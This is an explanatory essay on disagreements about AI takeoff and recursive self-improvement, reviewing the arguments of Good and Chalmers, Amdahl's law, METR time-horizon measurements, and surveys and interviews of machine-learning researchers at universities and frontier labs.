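# Software engineers and machine-learning researchers on AI takeoff: how their views differ and who is placed to judge

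## What is the disagreement about, and between whom?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last months or a few years. Engineers, researchers and forecasters disagree about whether one is coming, and most of the argument depends on whether AI systems will do the work of the people who now develop AI.

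I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the idea in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good expected machines to design all later machines, and declined to guess what principles they would use.

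The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the steps in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can design a better machine than any that people could design, and since people designed it, it can design one better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on. Chalmers acknowledged that this assumes there is such a thing as intelligence, that it can be compared across systems, and that nothing gets in the way, such as a war, a ban or lack of interest.

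Good's reasoning gives the order of events but not the size of each step or how long it takes. If each machine outdoes its maker by half the previous margin, the series can continue forever without rising above human level by more than twice the first margin. An explosion needs steps that stay the same size or come faster. Chalmers gives an example in which both happen. A machine takes two years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The successor does the same job in one year, the next machine does it in six months, and within four years there have been infinitely many generations. Physics rules out an infinite number, as Chalmers says, but the process could go a very long way before reaching physical limits.

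### Three questions that people run together

1. Can AI take over AI research, including the choice of which experiments to run?
2. When will that happen?
3. Would AI progress then become dramatically faster, and by how much?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Early timelines were inaccurate. By Chalmers's account, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, predicted in 1996 that the intelligence explosion would come by 2021, an estimate he has since dropped. These errors are evidence against the forecasters' dates but don't undermine Good's reasoning. Chalmers took that reasoning seriously, but in 2010 he would still have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040.

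Someone can be certain that AI will do everything an AI researcher does and still not expect an intelligence explosion. Suppose a typical project now takes ten weeks, with six spent on thinking, coding and analysis, and four on waiting for training runs to finish. An AI that did the six weeks' work instantly would cut the project to four weeks, making research two and a half times as fast. A more capable AI would not speed it up further, because the training runs would still take four weeks.

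Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. However large *s* gets, the overall speedup stays below 1/(1 − *p*). In the example, *p* is 0.6, so the limit is 2.5.

One reply is that a better researcher would not need the same four weeks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give both sides in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. Researchers made of software, however fast they are, still have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results, but more capable systems might form better hypotheses and need fewer experiments. Genewein and colleagues leave open which effect would be stronger.

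They also distinguish two kinds of growth that people tend to confuse when they talk about an "explosion". In exponential growth, a quantity rises by a constant percentage each year. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity does, and mathematically the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, growth could be hyperbolic, at least for a while. In real systems, constraints slow growth and the curve bends into an S, but nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research.

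The reverse combination exists too. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company that makes the Claude models considers the case in which Claude never learns to choose good research problems. Anthropic still expects progress to accelerate, because people would spend their time choosing problems, hand over the rest, and so steer far more work each. That is a no on full takeover and a yes on faster progress. (The same essay mentions that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, now that Claude writes most of it. Amdahl's law again.)

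### What "recursive self-improvement" can mean

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that AI systems improve AI systems, including the process of improvement, so that each generation helps build a better one. An intelligence explosion is the extreme case, in which the improvement keeps accelerating and no longer needs human work. Many people use "RSI" to mean an intelligence explosion, and many others use it for something much weaker than either definition.

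Even the companies that build the models define recursive self-improvement differently. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press explainer, reports that some count any contribution from AI to improving a model, while others count only AI that pursues the goal fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that a kind of recursive self-improvement had been going on for years, since people use each generation of models to help write the code for the next. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet".

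On this point, the apparent disagreement between Thickstun and Anthropic may be only about what counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI). They could agree, hour by hour, on what people and models did at a company last month and still differ on whether to call it RSI.

Much of the technical work falls between these two uses. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and asked, among other things, who checks the improvement. Sometimes a person reviews each change. Sometimes an automatic test checks the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all the papers describe the second arrangement, and in nearly all of them the standard for improvement comes from outside the system and stays fixed.

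An intelligence explosion requires more than removing people from the process. Software that tunes a model's training settings can run unsupervised, and Genewein and colleagues list it among the weak forms of recursive self-improvement (RSI) already at work. But ordinary tuning software does not get better at tuning. In 2015, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished weak RSI, which raises performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns, from strong RSI, which improves the ability to improve. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this classification and concludes that, as of July 2026, no deployed system had convincingly reached strong RSI.

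A self-improvement loop can run through a whole organisation of AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. It doesn't have to be a single program rewriting its own code, although the word "self" suggests that. The test is whether the gains from one round help to produce the next, and a rising share of work done by AI does not show that they do.

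Some engineers regard the loose use of "recursive self-improvement" as a trick. The software consultant Matt Heusser (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, accuses AI companies of equivocation. The public hears about a machine that makes itself ever more intelligent, which is roughly what Yudkowsky meant by the term around 2002, but Heusser argues that people now mean a model that gathers the data and runs the training for the next model. The complaint has some force, because using the same term makes the modest claim sound as dramatic as the bold one. It is weaker as a charge that the companies have changed the subject, since the machine Good described also designed better machines rather than rewriting itself.

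Part of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same definitions. Thickstun thought that attempts to have models train better models had produced minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, told the same reporters that the companies were now much closer to such leaps.

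### Who is arguing

Practitioners are software engineers who build products and use AI tools but do not research or train frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. They see how the tools affect real software, with its old systems, half-written requirements and strange lines of code that only one colleague can explain, and they are still there when something breaks a month later. They do not see training runs or unreleased models, and their daily work gives them little evidence about whether AI could invent a better learning method. Heusser's argument that models cannot train much better successors without people, for example, rests mainly on published estimates of training costs and published research on how models degrade when they train on other models' output. That evidence may be good, but it is public, and years of shipping software add little to it.

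Academic machine-learning researchers know the methods first-hand and have watched many promising ones fail. They usually work with the open literature and the models that companies release, and they have far less compute (the computing power used to train models, run them and carry out experiments) than the companies do. They know only what the companies choose to publish about their internal work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own survey and note that the missing information concerns the most advanced work.

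Researchers at frontier labs, the companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models, by contrast see the unreleased systems, the failed experiments and how much of their own week they now hand to AI. They see less of how the same tools work in places like insurance companies and hospitals, where the code is unfamiliar and managers are cautious, and they see little of rival labs. Outsiders also have trouble checking what lab researchers report. In November 2026 the evaluator METR published an assessment, commissioned by Anthropic, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.

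Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Many have no daily contact with AI research, but they are practiced at assigning probabilities, starting from how often similar things have happened before, and finding out afterwards how wrong they were. This skill is hard to apply to takeoff because there are few comparable cases and a forecast may take decades to resolve.

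These groups increasingly overlap. Frontier labs employ many engineers who keep the training systems running but have never published research on learning. Their work is close to that of practitioners, but they have insiders' access. Some lab staff now direct coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) instead of programming by hand. One Anthropic employee said in the company's essay that they hadn't written any code for about five months. Universities and labs also share people. Marcus Hutter and Thore Graepel, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, each list a university post as well as their affiliation with the company.

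The claim that engineers doubt AI takeoff and researchers believe in it is too crude to test, because a pollster would group an engineer at an AI lab with the engineers when sorting by job but with the researchers when sorting by employer.

### Two organisations that keep score

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies what advanced AI systems can do and what risks they carry. It tests models on its own tasks and works with AI developers on published assessments.

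METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs to do the task. To find the 50% time horizon, METR times skilled people on each task, fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to those times, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

When METR's researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the best models scored about 50 minutes. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, about the most that the tasks of the time could measure. METR therefore used longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The exponential trend continued on some abilities,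 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models remained weaker at work that required judgment. METR's staff asked the models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful.

People often misread the time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the model usually finishes several times faster. It does not mean that the model can replace an employee for two hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, who lacks a regular employee's background knowledge. Its standard tasks are also self-contained, and a program can score them. An engineer who has spent years on one system may therefore fairly report that the steep graph does not match their experience with the tool.

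The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting tournaments, studies how well people predict. It asks superforecasters, AI specialists and members of the public the same questions about AI and compares their answers with what happens.

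## What do machine-learning researchers as a whole expect?

The longest-running record of researchers' opinions comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which surveyed people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The newest results came out in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. In the previous round, the date by which researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving had already moved 13 years closer.

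That earlier round, from the autumn of 2023, had 2,778 respondents. (AI Impacts calls the 2024 survey the largest of its time, which seems inconsistent with its own figures.) *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 answers question by question, in enough detail to show how firmly researchers hold their views. But the answers are three years old. Respondents gave them more than a year before METR reported a time horizon of 50 minutes, so their opinions were about much weaker models.

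### When machines could do everything

The central question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that nothing seriously disrupted science in the meantime.

Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates and then averaged the curves. The average curve puts the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

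The 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. (AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* first gave it as 2059, and later data cleaning added a year.) About fourteen months after the 2022 survey, and after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date had dropped to 2047. AI Impacts had also begun inviting researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this made little difference to opinion.

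Estimates for concrete tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks included in both rounds, researchers moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. Part of the reason is that respondents already expected most of the tasks within a decade, so they had less room to revise. Still, ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' general outlook more than their estimates for particular tasks.

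*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the history of such polls as a consistent shift toward earlier dates, but its own figures don't quite support this. The first poll it covers, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, put the 50% date at around the middle of the century, which is earlier than the 2061 estimate that followed. Up to 2023, the estimates moved very little for years and then had one large revision.

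### How a change of wording moves the date by 69 years

AI Impacts asked other respondents, chosen at random, a similar question about occupations instead of tasks. It asked when unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues call this full automation of labor. The average forecast was a 50% chance of it by 2116.

The forecasts for HLMI and full automation are 69 years apart, and the gap was more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022 as well. These dates are hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in a surgeon's job, or any other. So full automation should arrive with HLMI or very soon after.

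Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have made full automation seem more remote. People may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" and mental work when they read "task". Some may have ignored the instructions and estimated when employers would actually replace everyone. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue undisturbed.

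Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for years or for probabilities. AI Impacts gave half of them fixed probabilities and asked for years ("when would you say 50%?"), and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). For HLMI, the first group reached 50% after 17 years and the second after 34. If AI Impacts had used only one version, the published date would have been 2040 or 2057. The actual published date, 2047, gives both versions equal weight, and nobody knows which one produces better forecasts.

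Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the same answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and argued against quoting a single median year. He combined the questions on tasks and occupations and arrived at a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range is a much fairer account of what the respondents said than "2047".

Someone with a considered view about when machines will surpass people should give roughly the same date however the question is asked. Many respondents evidently had no such view and formed one while answering the survey. They also seem not to have realized how much they disagreed with each other. Individual HLMI forecasts varied enormously, yet when AI Impacts asked some respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, only 10% answered "a lot".

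This problem affects the 13-year shift less than the date itself, because AI Impacts kept its wording almost identical from year to year. The forecast for all occupations also moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, from 2164 to 2116. Even the later of the two HLMI versions, at 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. So researchers did change their minds, although few had a firm date in mind to begin with.

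### What they expect after that

These dates don't show whether progress would then speed up. AI Impacts asked each participant one of three questions about this, so each result is based on about 300 people's answers (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*).

In one question, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely they found a version of the argument that goes back to Good to be "broadly correct". The argument was that if "AI systems do nearly all research and development", better AI "will accelerate the pace of technological progress, including further progress in AI", and that within less than five years this loop could make technology advance more than ten times as fast.

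*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first round, gives the full spread of answers from 2016:

| Is the argument broadly correct? | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

In 2016, half of respondents leaned against the argument, 29% leaned towards it, and only a fifth answered "about even". The rest were spread fairly evenly across the answers on either side, with the largest single group choosing the most sceptical one. Grace and colleagues describe the results since 2016 more favourably, saying that a majority of respondents have considered the argument at least about as likely as not to be correct. In 2016 that majority was very small and included everyone who answered "about even", which has been the median answer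 in every round through 2023.

The word "could" also makes the argument easier to accept, since a respondent might agree that a feedback loop could make progress ten times faster and still expect that it won't.

The two other questions asked for forecasts. One was about the chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years and thirty years after HLMI. The other was about the chance that AI would by then be vastly better than people at all professions. Here are the median answers beside the HLMI date:

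| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Explosion argument broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Dramatically faster progress 2 years after HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatically faster progress 30 years after HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than people 2 years after HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than people 30 years after HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

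The question about vastly better AI is the closest to a direct question about a fast takeoff. The median researcher put the chance of such AI within two years at 10%, but the typical respondent expected a dramatic acceleration over thirty years, which amounts to a slow takeoff.

The lower rows of the table change very little. After ChatGPT's release, researchers' expected wait for HLMI fell by 13 years, but their opinions about what would follow it stayed where they had been in 2016. When AI arrives and how fast it then improves are separate questions, and researchers revised only their answer to the first. The stability may mean little, though, because 10%, 20% and 80% are also the round numbers people choose when they have no model of the process.

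All three questions also cover only the period after HLMI, which requires machines to beat people at everything, including wiring a house. AI that could do AI research but not electrical work would fall short of HLMI, but it might already have set off a rapid acceleration. Respondents who expect an intelligence explosion to produce HLMI can't express that view in their answers to these questions. AI Impacts did ask separately when the occupation of AI researcher could be automated.

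AI Impacts also asked respondents how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if only half as much of some input had gone into it. They thought a slower fall in the price of computing would have reduced progress the most. Halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have reduced it the least, though still substantially. If they are right, adding many automated researchers without more computing power would speed up AI progress less than their number suggests, for the reason given by Amdahl's law.

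This is weak evidence, though. So many people answered that halving an input would have prevented either none of the progress or all of it that Grace and colleagues thought some had misunderstood the question. Halving the number of researchers is also a very different change from multiplying it by a hundred.

### Who answers and who stays away

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, every author it could reach from the previous year's papers at five conferences and one journal. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts offered $50 and sent many reminders, and 15% took part.

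Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was among the 85% who didn't respond. She told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that she generally doesn't answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected that such surveys attract more junior people, who get less email or are keen to have their voices heard. She also objected that the list of venues left out the main AI ethics conferences.

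Grace replied to complaints of this kind in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, so few could have quit because they saw questions about human extinction. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many respondents could have been safety campaigners. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought gave a median 5% chance of human extinction, or of something similarly permanent and severe, the same as everyone else.

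She also looked for groups that were less likely to reply. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, and people with an undergraduate degree from Asia at 84% of that rate. The latter group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents, so more replies from them would have made the overall forecast earlier.

Grace was mainly answering the charge that worried people had inflated the extinction figures, and on that her replies are convincing. They are less conclusive about the speed of progress, because a researcher who finds AI thrilling and never thinks about its dangers might also be unusually willing to spend fifteen minutes on "the future of AI progress". If people who expect HLMI soon were one and a half times as likely to reply as everyone else, a 40% share among respondents would correspond to 31% of the field. That would be a real error, but a small one compared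 with the 69-year gap from rewording a question.

Other critics objected to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read them and declined to take part. He said that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume HLMI would be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions on extinction never specified how it would happen. Grace answered that knowing whether researchers consider this risk serious is worth at least one survey.

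Dietterich's complaint about assumptions applies to all the forecasts of what follows HLMI. It is reasonable to ask people to assume HLMI, but readers then have to remember that the answers depend on that assumption. An even chance of HLMI by 2047, followed by a 20% chance of dramatic acceleration within two years, gives roughly a 10% chance of both. That figure is very rough, because the two estimates come from different people and medians don't multiply cleanly. Quoting the 20% alone as researchers' forecast of an explosion would still about double the combined estimate.

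AI Impacts has received funding from backers of effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources, many of whose members worry about extinction from AI. Grace says that she has little reason to please anyone because funding for this kind of work is easy to find, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 paying respondents in order to reduce bias and then reintroduce it. That is a good answer to the suspicion that someone skewed the results, but it doesn't quite answer the milder worry that funders influence which topics get surveyed.

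Grace shares some of her critics' doubts about the accuracy of her survey's answers. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. Grace lists the inconsistency of experts' predictions as the survey's first serious weakness, and points out that the answers differ so much that most respondents must be far from correct. She still thinks rough guesses are worth having, because governments make decisions about AI anyway and would otherwise rely on somebody's unstated guess.

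### Surveys that appear to contradict one another

A team at University College London objected to asking researchers for predictions. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team wrote that the value of researchers' perspectives lay in how they perceived risk, not in their power to predict. The team therefore asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

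The survey ran in June and July 2024, and 3,718 of the 4,260 researchers in its final sample answered this question. About 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 11%, followed by misuse at 10%, misinformation at 9% and jobs at 7%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology and don't expect a superintelligence.

That conclusion goes further than the question supports. A researcher can put the chance of human extinction at 5%, as the median respondent to AI Impacts did, and still worry a lot about fake news, which is already here. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the replies. It counted worries about alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), general safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%) under separate headings. Adding these to existential risk gives about 12% at most, since one reply could fall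 under several headings. That is still a minority, but it would rank beside malicious use at the top of the list.

The two teams also disagree about whose sample is better. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their London survey, while Grace puts it at 4%, against 15% for her own. Both figures for the London survey are correct. The team invited 99,516 people with papers in an online archive. Of these, 7.6% started the survey and 5.3% finished it, and 4.3% remained after the team removed incomplete replies and those without consent. Grace's 15% counts everyone who entered any answer, so it should be compared with the 7.6%, which makes her response rate about twice as high, not four times.

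O'Donovan and colleagues came closer to takeoff when they asked researchers whether they agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI with the full range of human abilities, is inevitable. Of those who answered, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The team did not define AGI or specify a date, so a researcher who expects it in 2030 and one who expects it in 2300 could both agree. Researchers who rejected inevitability were more likely to name hype as their chief worry (10%, against 2% of those who accepted it).

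A survey published by the AAAI in 2025 seems to point the other way. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of its 475 respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Sceptics of takeoff often cite this figure, but it concerns only one method of reaching AGI. A researcher may be sure that larger versions of today's systems will never be enough and still be confident that somebody will find the missing idea by 2040. The phrase "current AI approaches" has also become less clear as companies keep adding new training methods. People can reasonably disagree about whether a model from late 2026 is a scaled-up version of what the respondents had in mind.

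For takeoff, whether scaling alone can produce AGI matters less than whether it can produce systems good enough at AI research to discover what is missing. The AAAI survey leaves that second question open. If scaling can produce such systems, an intelligence explosion could happen even if the 76% are right to doubt that scaling alone will lead to AGI. But if finding the missing idea takes the same ability that scaled-up systems lack, their doubt is a strong argument against an explosion.

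One researcher could give the majority or median answer in every one of these surveys without contradicting herself. She would think that current methods will not lead to AGI, that AGI is nevertheless inevitable, that HLMI has an even chance of arriving by 2047, and that a dramatic acceleration within the following two years is unlikely. She would put the chance of extinction at 5% and worry most about criminals using AI. A journalist could accurately describe her as a believer or a sceptic, depending on which survey she had answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date of 2050 for general AI from the institute's own expert panel, using its own definition.

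The same caution applies to opinions about how fast AI should develop. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Researchers may well have become more alarmed during three years of rapid progress, but some people want to restrain the few most powerful models without wanting all of AI to move more slowly.

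Both AI Impacts and the London team found their respondents through published papers. In the London sample, 77% worked at universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or the public sector. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that researchers' opinions could become harder to collect as AI research moves into companies with reasons to keep secrets. Surveys that find respondents this way are least likely to reach the people who train the most capable models and don't publish what they learn.

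## Why do researchers inside AI companies expect faster change than academics?

Surveys of published authors tend to miss researchers who work at AI companies. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed some of them for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025, they spoke for 40 to 60 minutes each with 25 researchers, including people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that does AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

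### Twenty-five interviews

Field and colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed, and 25 (14%) agreed. The team found seven by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops at two large machine-learning conferences, and ten through personal contacts and earlier interviewees, whom they asked to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven were research scientists at frontier labs and four had left such jobs. Nine were academics (three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five PhD students). The other five worked at large technology companies, a startup and nonprofits.

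The interviewers gave everyone the same definition of an intelligence explosion. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But in 16 of the transcripts, interviewees expressed doubts about explosive growth. The obstacle they cited most often was compute, and many also thought that choosing good ideas would be harder for AI than carrying them out.

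Since the sample had only nine academics, at least seven of those 16 doubters worked outside universities. Some people held the view one would expect from the other group. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Participant 6, who worked at a frontier lab, complained that academics seemed "less clued in" than many politicians, but expected AI's takeover of research to be "much more gradual" than people imagine.

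In a later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) counted 21 interviewees who had clearly said how they expected AI to progress. Twelve expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. The others thought something was missing, such as memory, creativity or the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. One PhD student doubted that the language models of 2025 could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance. The same student still expected AI to speed up AI development within a year or two by finding much more efficient ways to do pre-training, the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model.

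The sample was not random. Many of the academics had written about self-improving AI or gone to workshops on related subjects, so they were probably more receptive than the average professor, and the real gap between labs and universities could be wider. But some of the recruits came through contacts from MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers and that funded the study, so the lab researchers may have been unusually interested in the subject too. Most of the academics were students, so the groups also differ in seniority.

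Field alone read the transcripts and worked out the themes, and no second person checked the sorting. To compare labs with universities, the team had Claude classify each transcript. (Using Anthropic's own model is slightly awkward in a study of how Anthropic and its rivals see the future, but the passages that Field and colleagues quote do fit the classification.)

The groups are also very small. Suppose six of the seven lab researchers and four of the nine academics saw a clear path. Even if employer made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in eight. The interviews are better evidence of why people disagree than of how many do.

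### What have insiders seen that academics have not?

Participant 10, who had left a frontier lab, attributed most of the difference to "just having first-person experience of how fast things have gone". People inside the labs remember what models were like two and four years ago, and the arguments against further progress that turned out to be wrong.

Researchers inside AI companies also have information that outsiders lack. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes in *When AI Builds AI* that public evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. One such release, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that an employee worked, and that the company was producing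 more code per person. An academic could not have found this out independently. But Wilmers and colleagues also found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

Secret information probably explains less of the difference than it seems to. When Field and colleagues asked what would count as progress, several interviewees cited METR's time horizons, which are public. Participant 1, a lab researcher, assumed that the horizon would double every four months and put 40-hour tasks about five doublings away, or around spring 2027. By May 2026 the horizon had already reached at least 16 hours, which was ahead of that forecast. The forecast was good, or at least not too aggressive, and an academic could have made it from the same graph.

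Early access to models is also too small an advantage to explain the disagreement. Someone who sees each model six months before the public should have a timeline about six months ahead of everyone else's. Early access gives them no obvious reason to disagree with a professor about whether AI research requires a conceptual breakthrough. Knowing about failed experiments or unpublished methods might give them one, but outsiders can't check that knowledge.

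Experience of progress is harder to dismiss, because a researcher learns something from making a confident objection and watching it fail. But researchers at today's frontier labs have mostly seen one long run of success, and they saw it at the companies that succeeded. An older academic may remember several promising methods that stopped improving.

Chinese companies would be a useful test, because their engineers also build capable models. Interviewees who knew the Chinese research community reported widespread doubt about an intelligence explosion, and a professor in China described the companies there as "very application oriented". If doubt is that widespread, building advanced AI isn't enough to make people believe in an explosion. But this evidence is second-hand and comes from very few people, and Chinese engineers' distance from the most advanced American models may also contribute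 to their doubt.

### Who joins a lab in the first place?

Lab researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities for frontier labs. This could produce a large gap in expectations even if nobody learned anything new or changed their mind. For example, imagine 1,000 new researchers, 300 of whom expect a fast takeoff. If 30% of these believers and 10% of the 700 doubters join labs, the labs will have 90 believers and 70 doubters, so 56% of their researchers will expect a fast takeoff. In the universities, 210 of the remaining 840 researchers will expect one, or 25%.

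Anthropic is probably the clearest case. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a company that built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity. People who think that fear is silly have many other places to work. (The company has since gone public, and Nolan writes about a divide between true believers and "IPO hopefuls", so newer recruits may have come for other reasons.)

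If a lab attracts people who already expect rapid progress, agreement among its staff is weaker evidence that progress will be rapid. The staff could still be right. Perhaps they read the evidence better than their colleagues did and joined for that reason.

Researchers would have to interview the same people before they joined a lab and again a few years later to separate selection from experience. Field and colleagues interviewed each person once. The four former lab researchers had mixed views, which might mean that belief fades outside the labs or that doubters are more likely to leave. It might also mean nothing, because the sample is so small.

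### Investors on one side, reviewers on the other

Some interviewees attributed the labs' expectations of faster change to their dependence on investors, who like to hear that something enormous is about to happen. A startup founder in the sample said that labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must manage investors' expectations. Lermen (2026) warns readers to keep this in mind when commercial labs make public statements, and gives two examples. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has predicted a fully automated research system by 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI research and development will take place with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

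Deliberate hype doesn't explain the interviews well, however, because Field and colleagues promised anonymity, and an anonymous remark to a safety researcher doesn't help anyone raise money. The more plausible worry is that researchers' financial interests shape what they sincerely believe. A researcher whose shares will be worth a fortune if AI automates research has a motive to find the argument that it will convincing.

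Academics also face professional pressure to be sceptical. Participant 18, a PhD student, said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participant 7, at a frontier lab, thought academics feared losing funding if they discussed it. One professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, in which "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough".

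Academics have reasons to be skeptical. AI researchers have failed to keep their promises for decades, and peer review catches mistakes because reviewers look for them. But if a professor would doubt any claim about rapid progress because skepticism is expected, whatever the evidence, their doubt about a particular claim provides no information. The same is true of a lab researcher who would believe any such claim.

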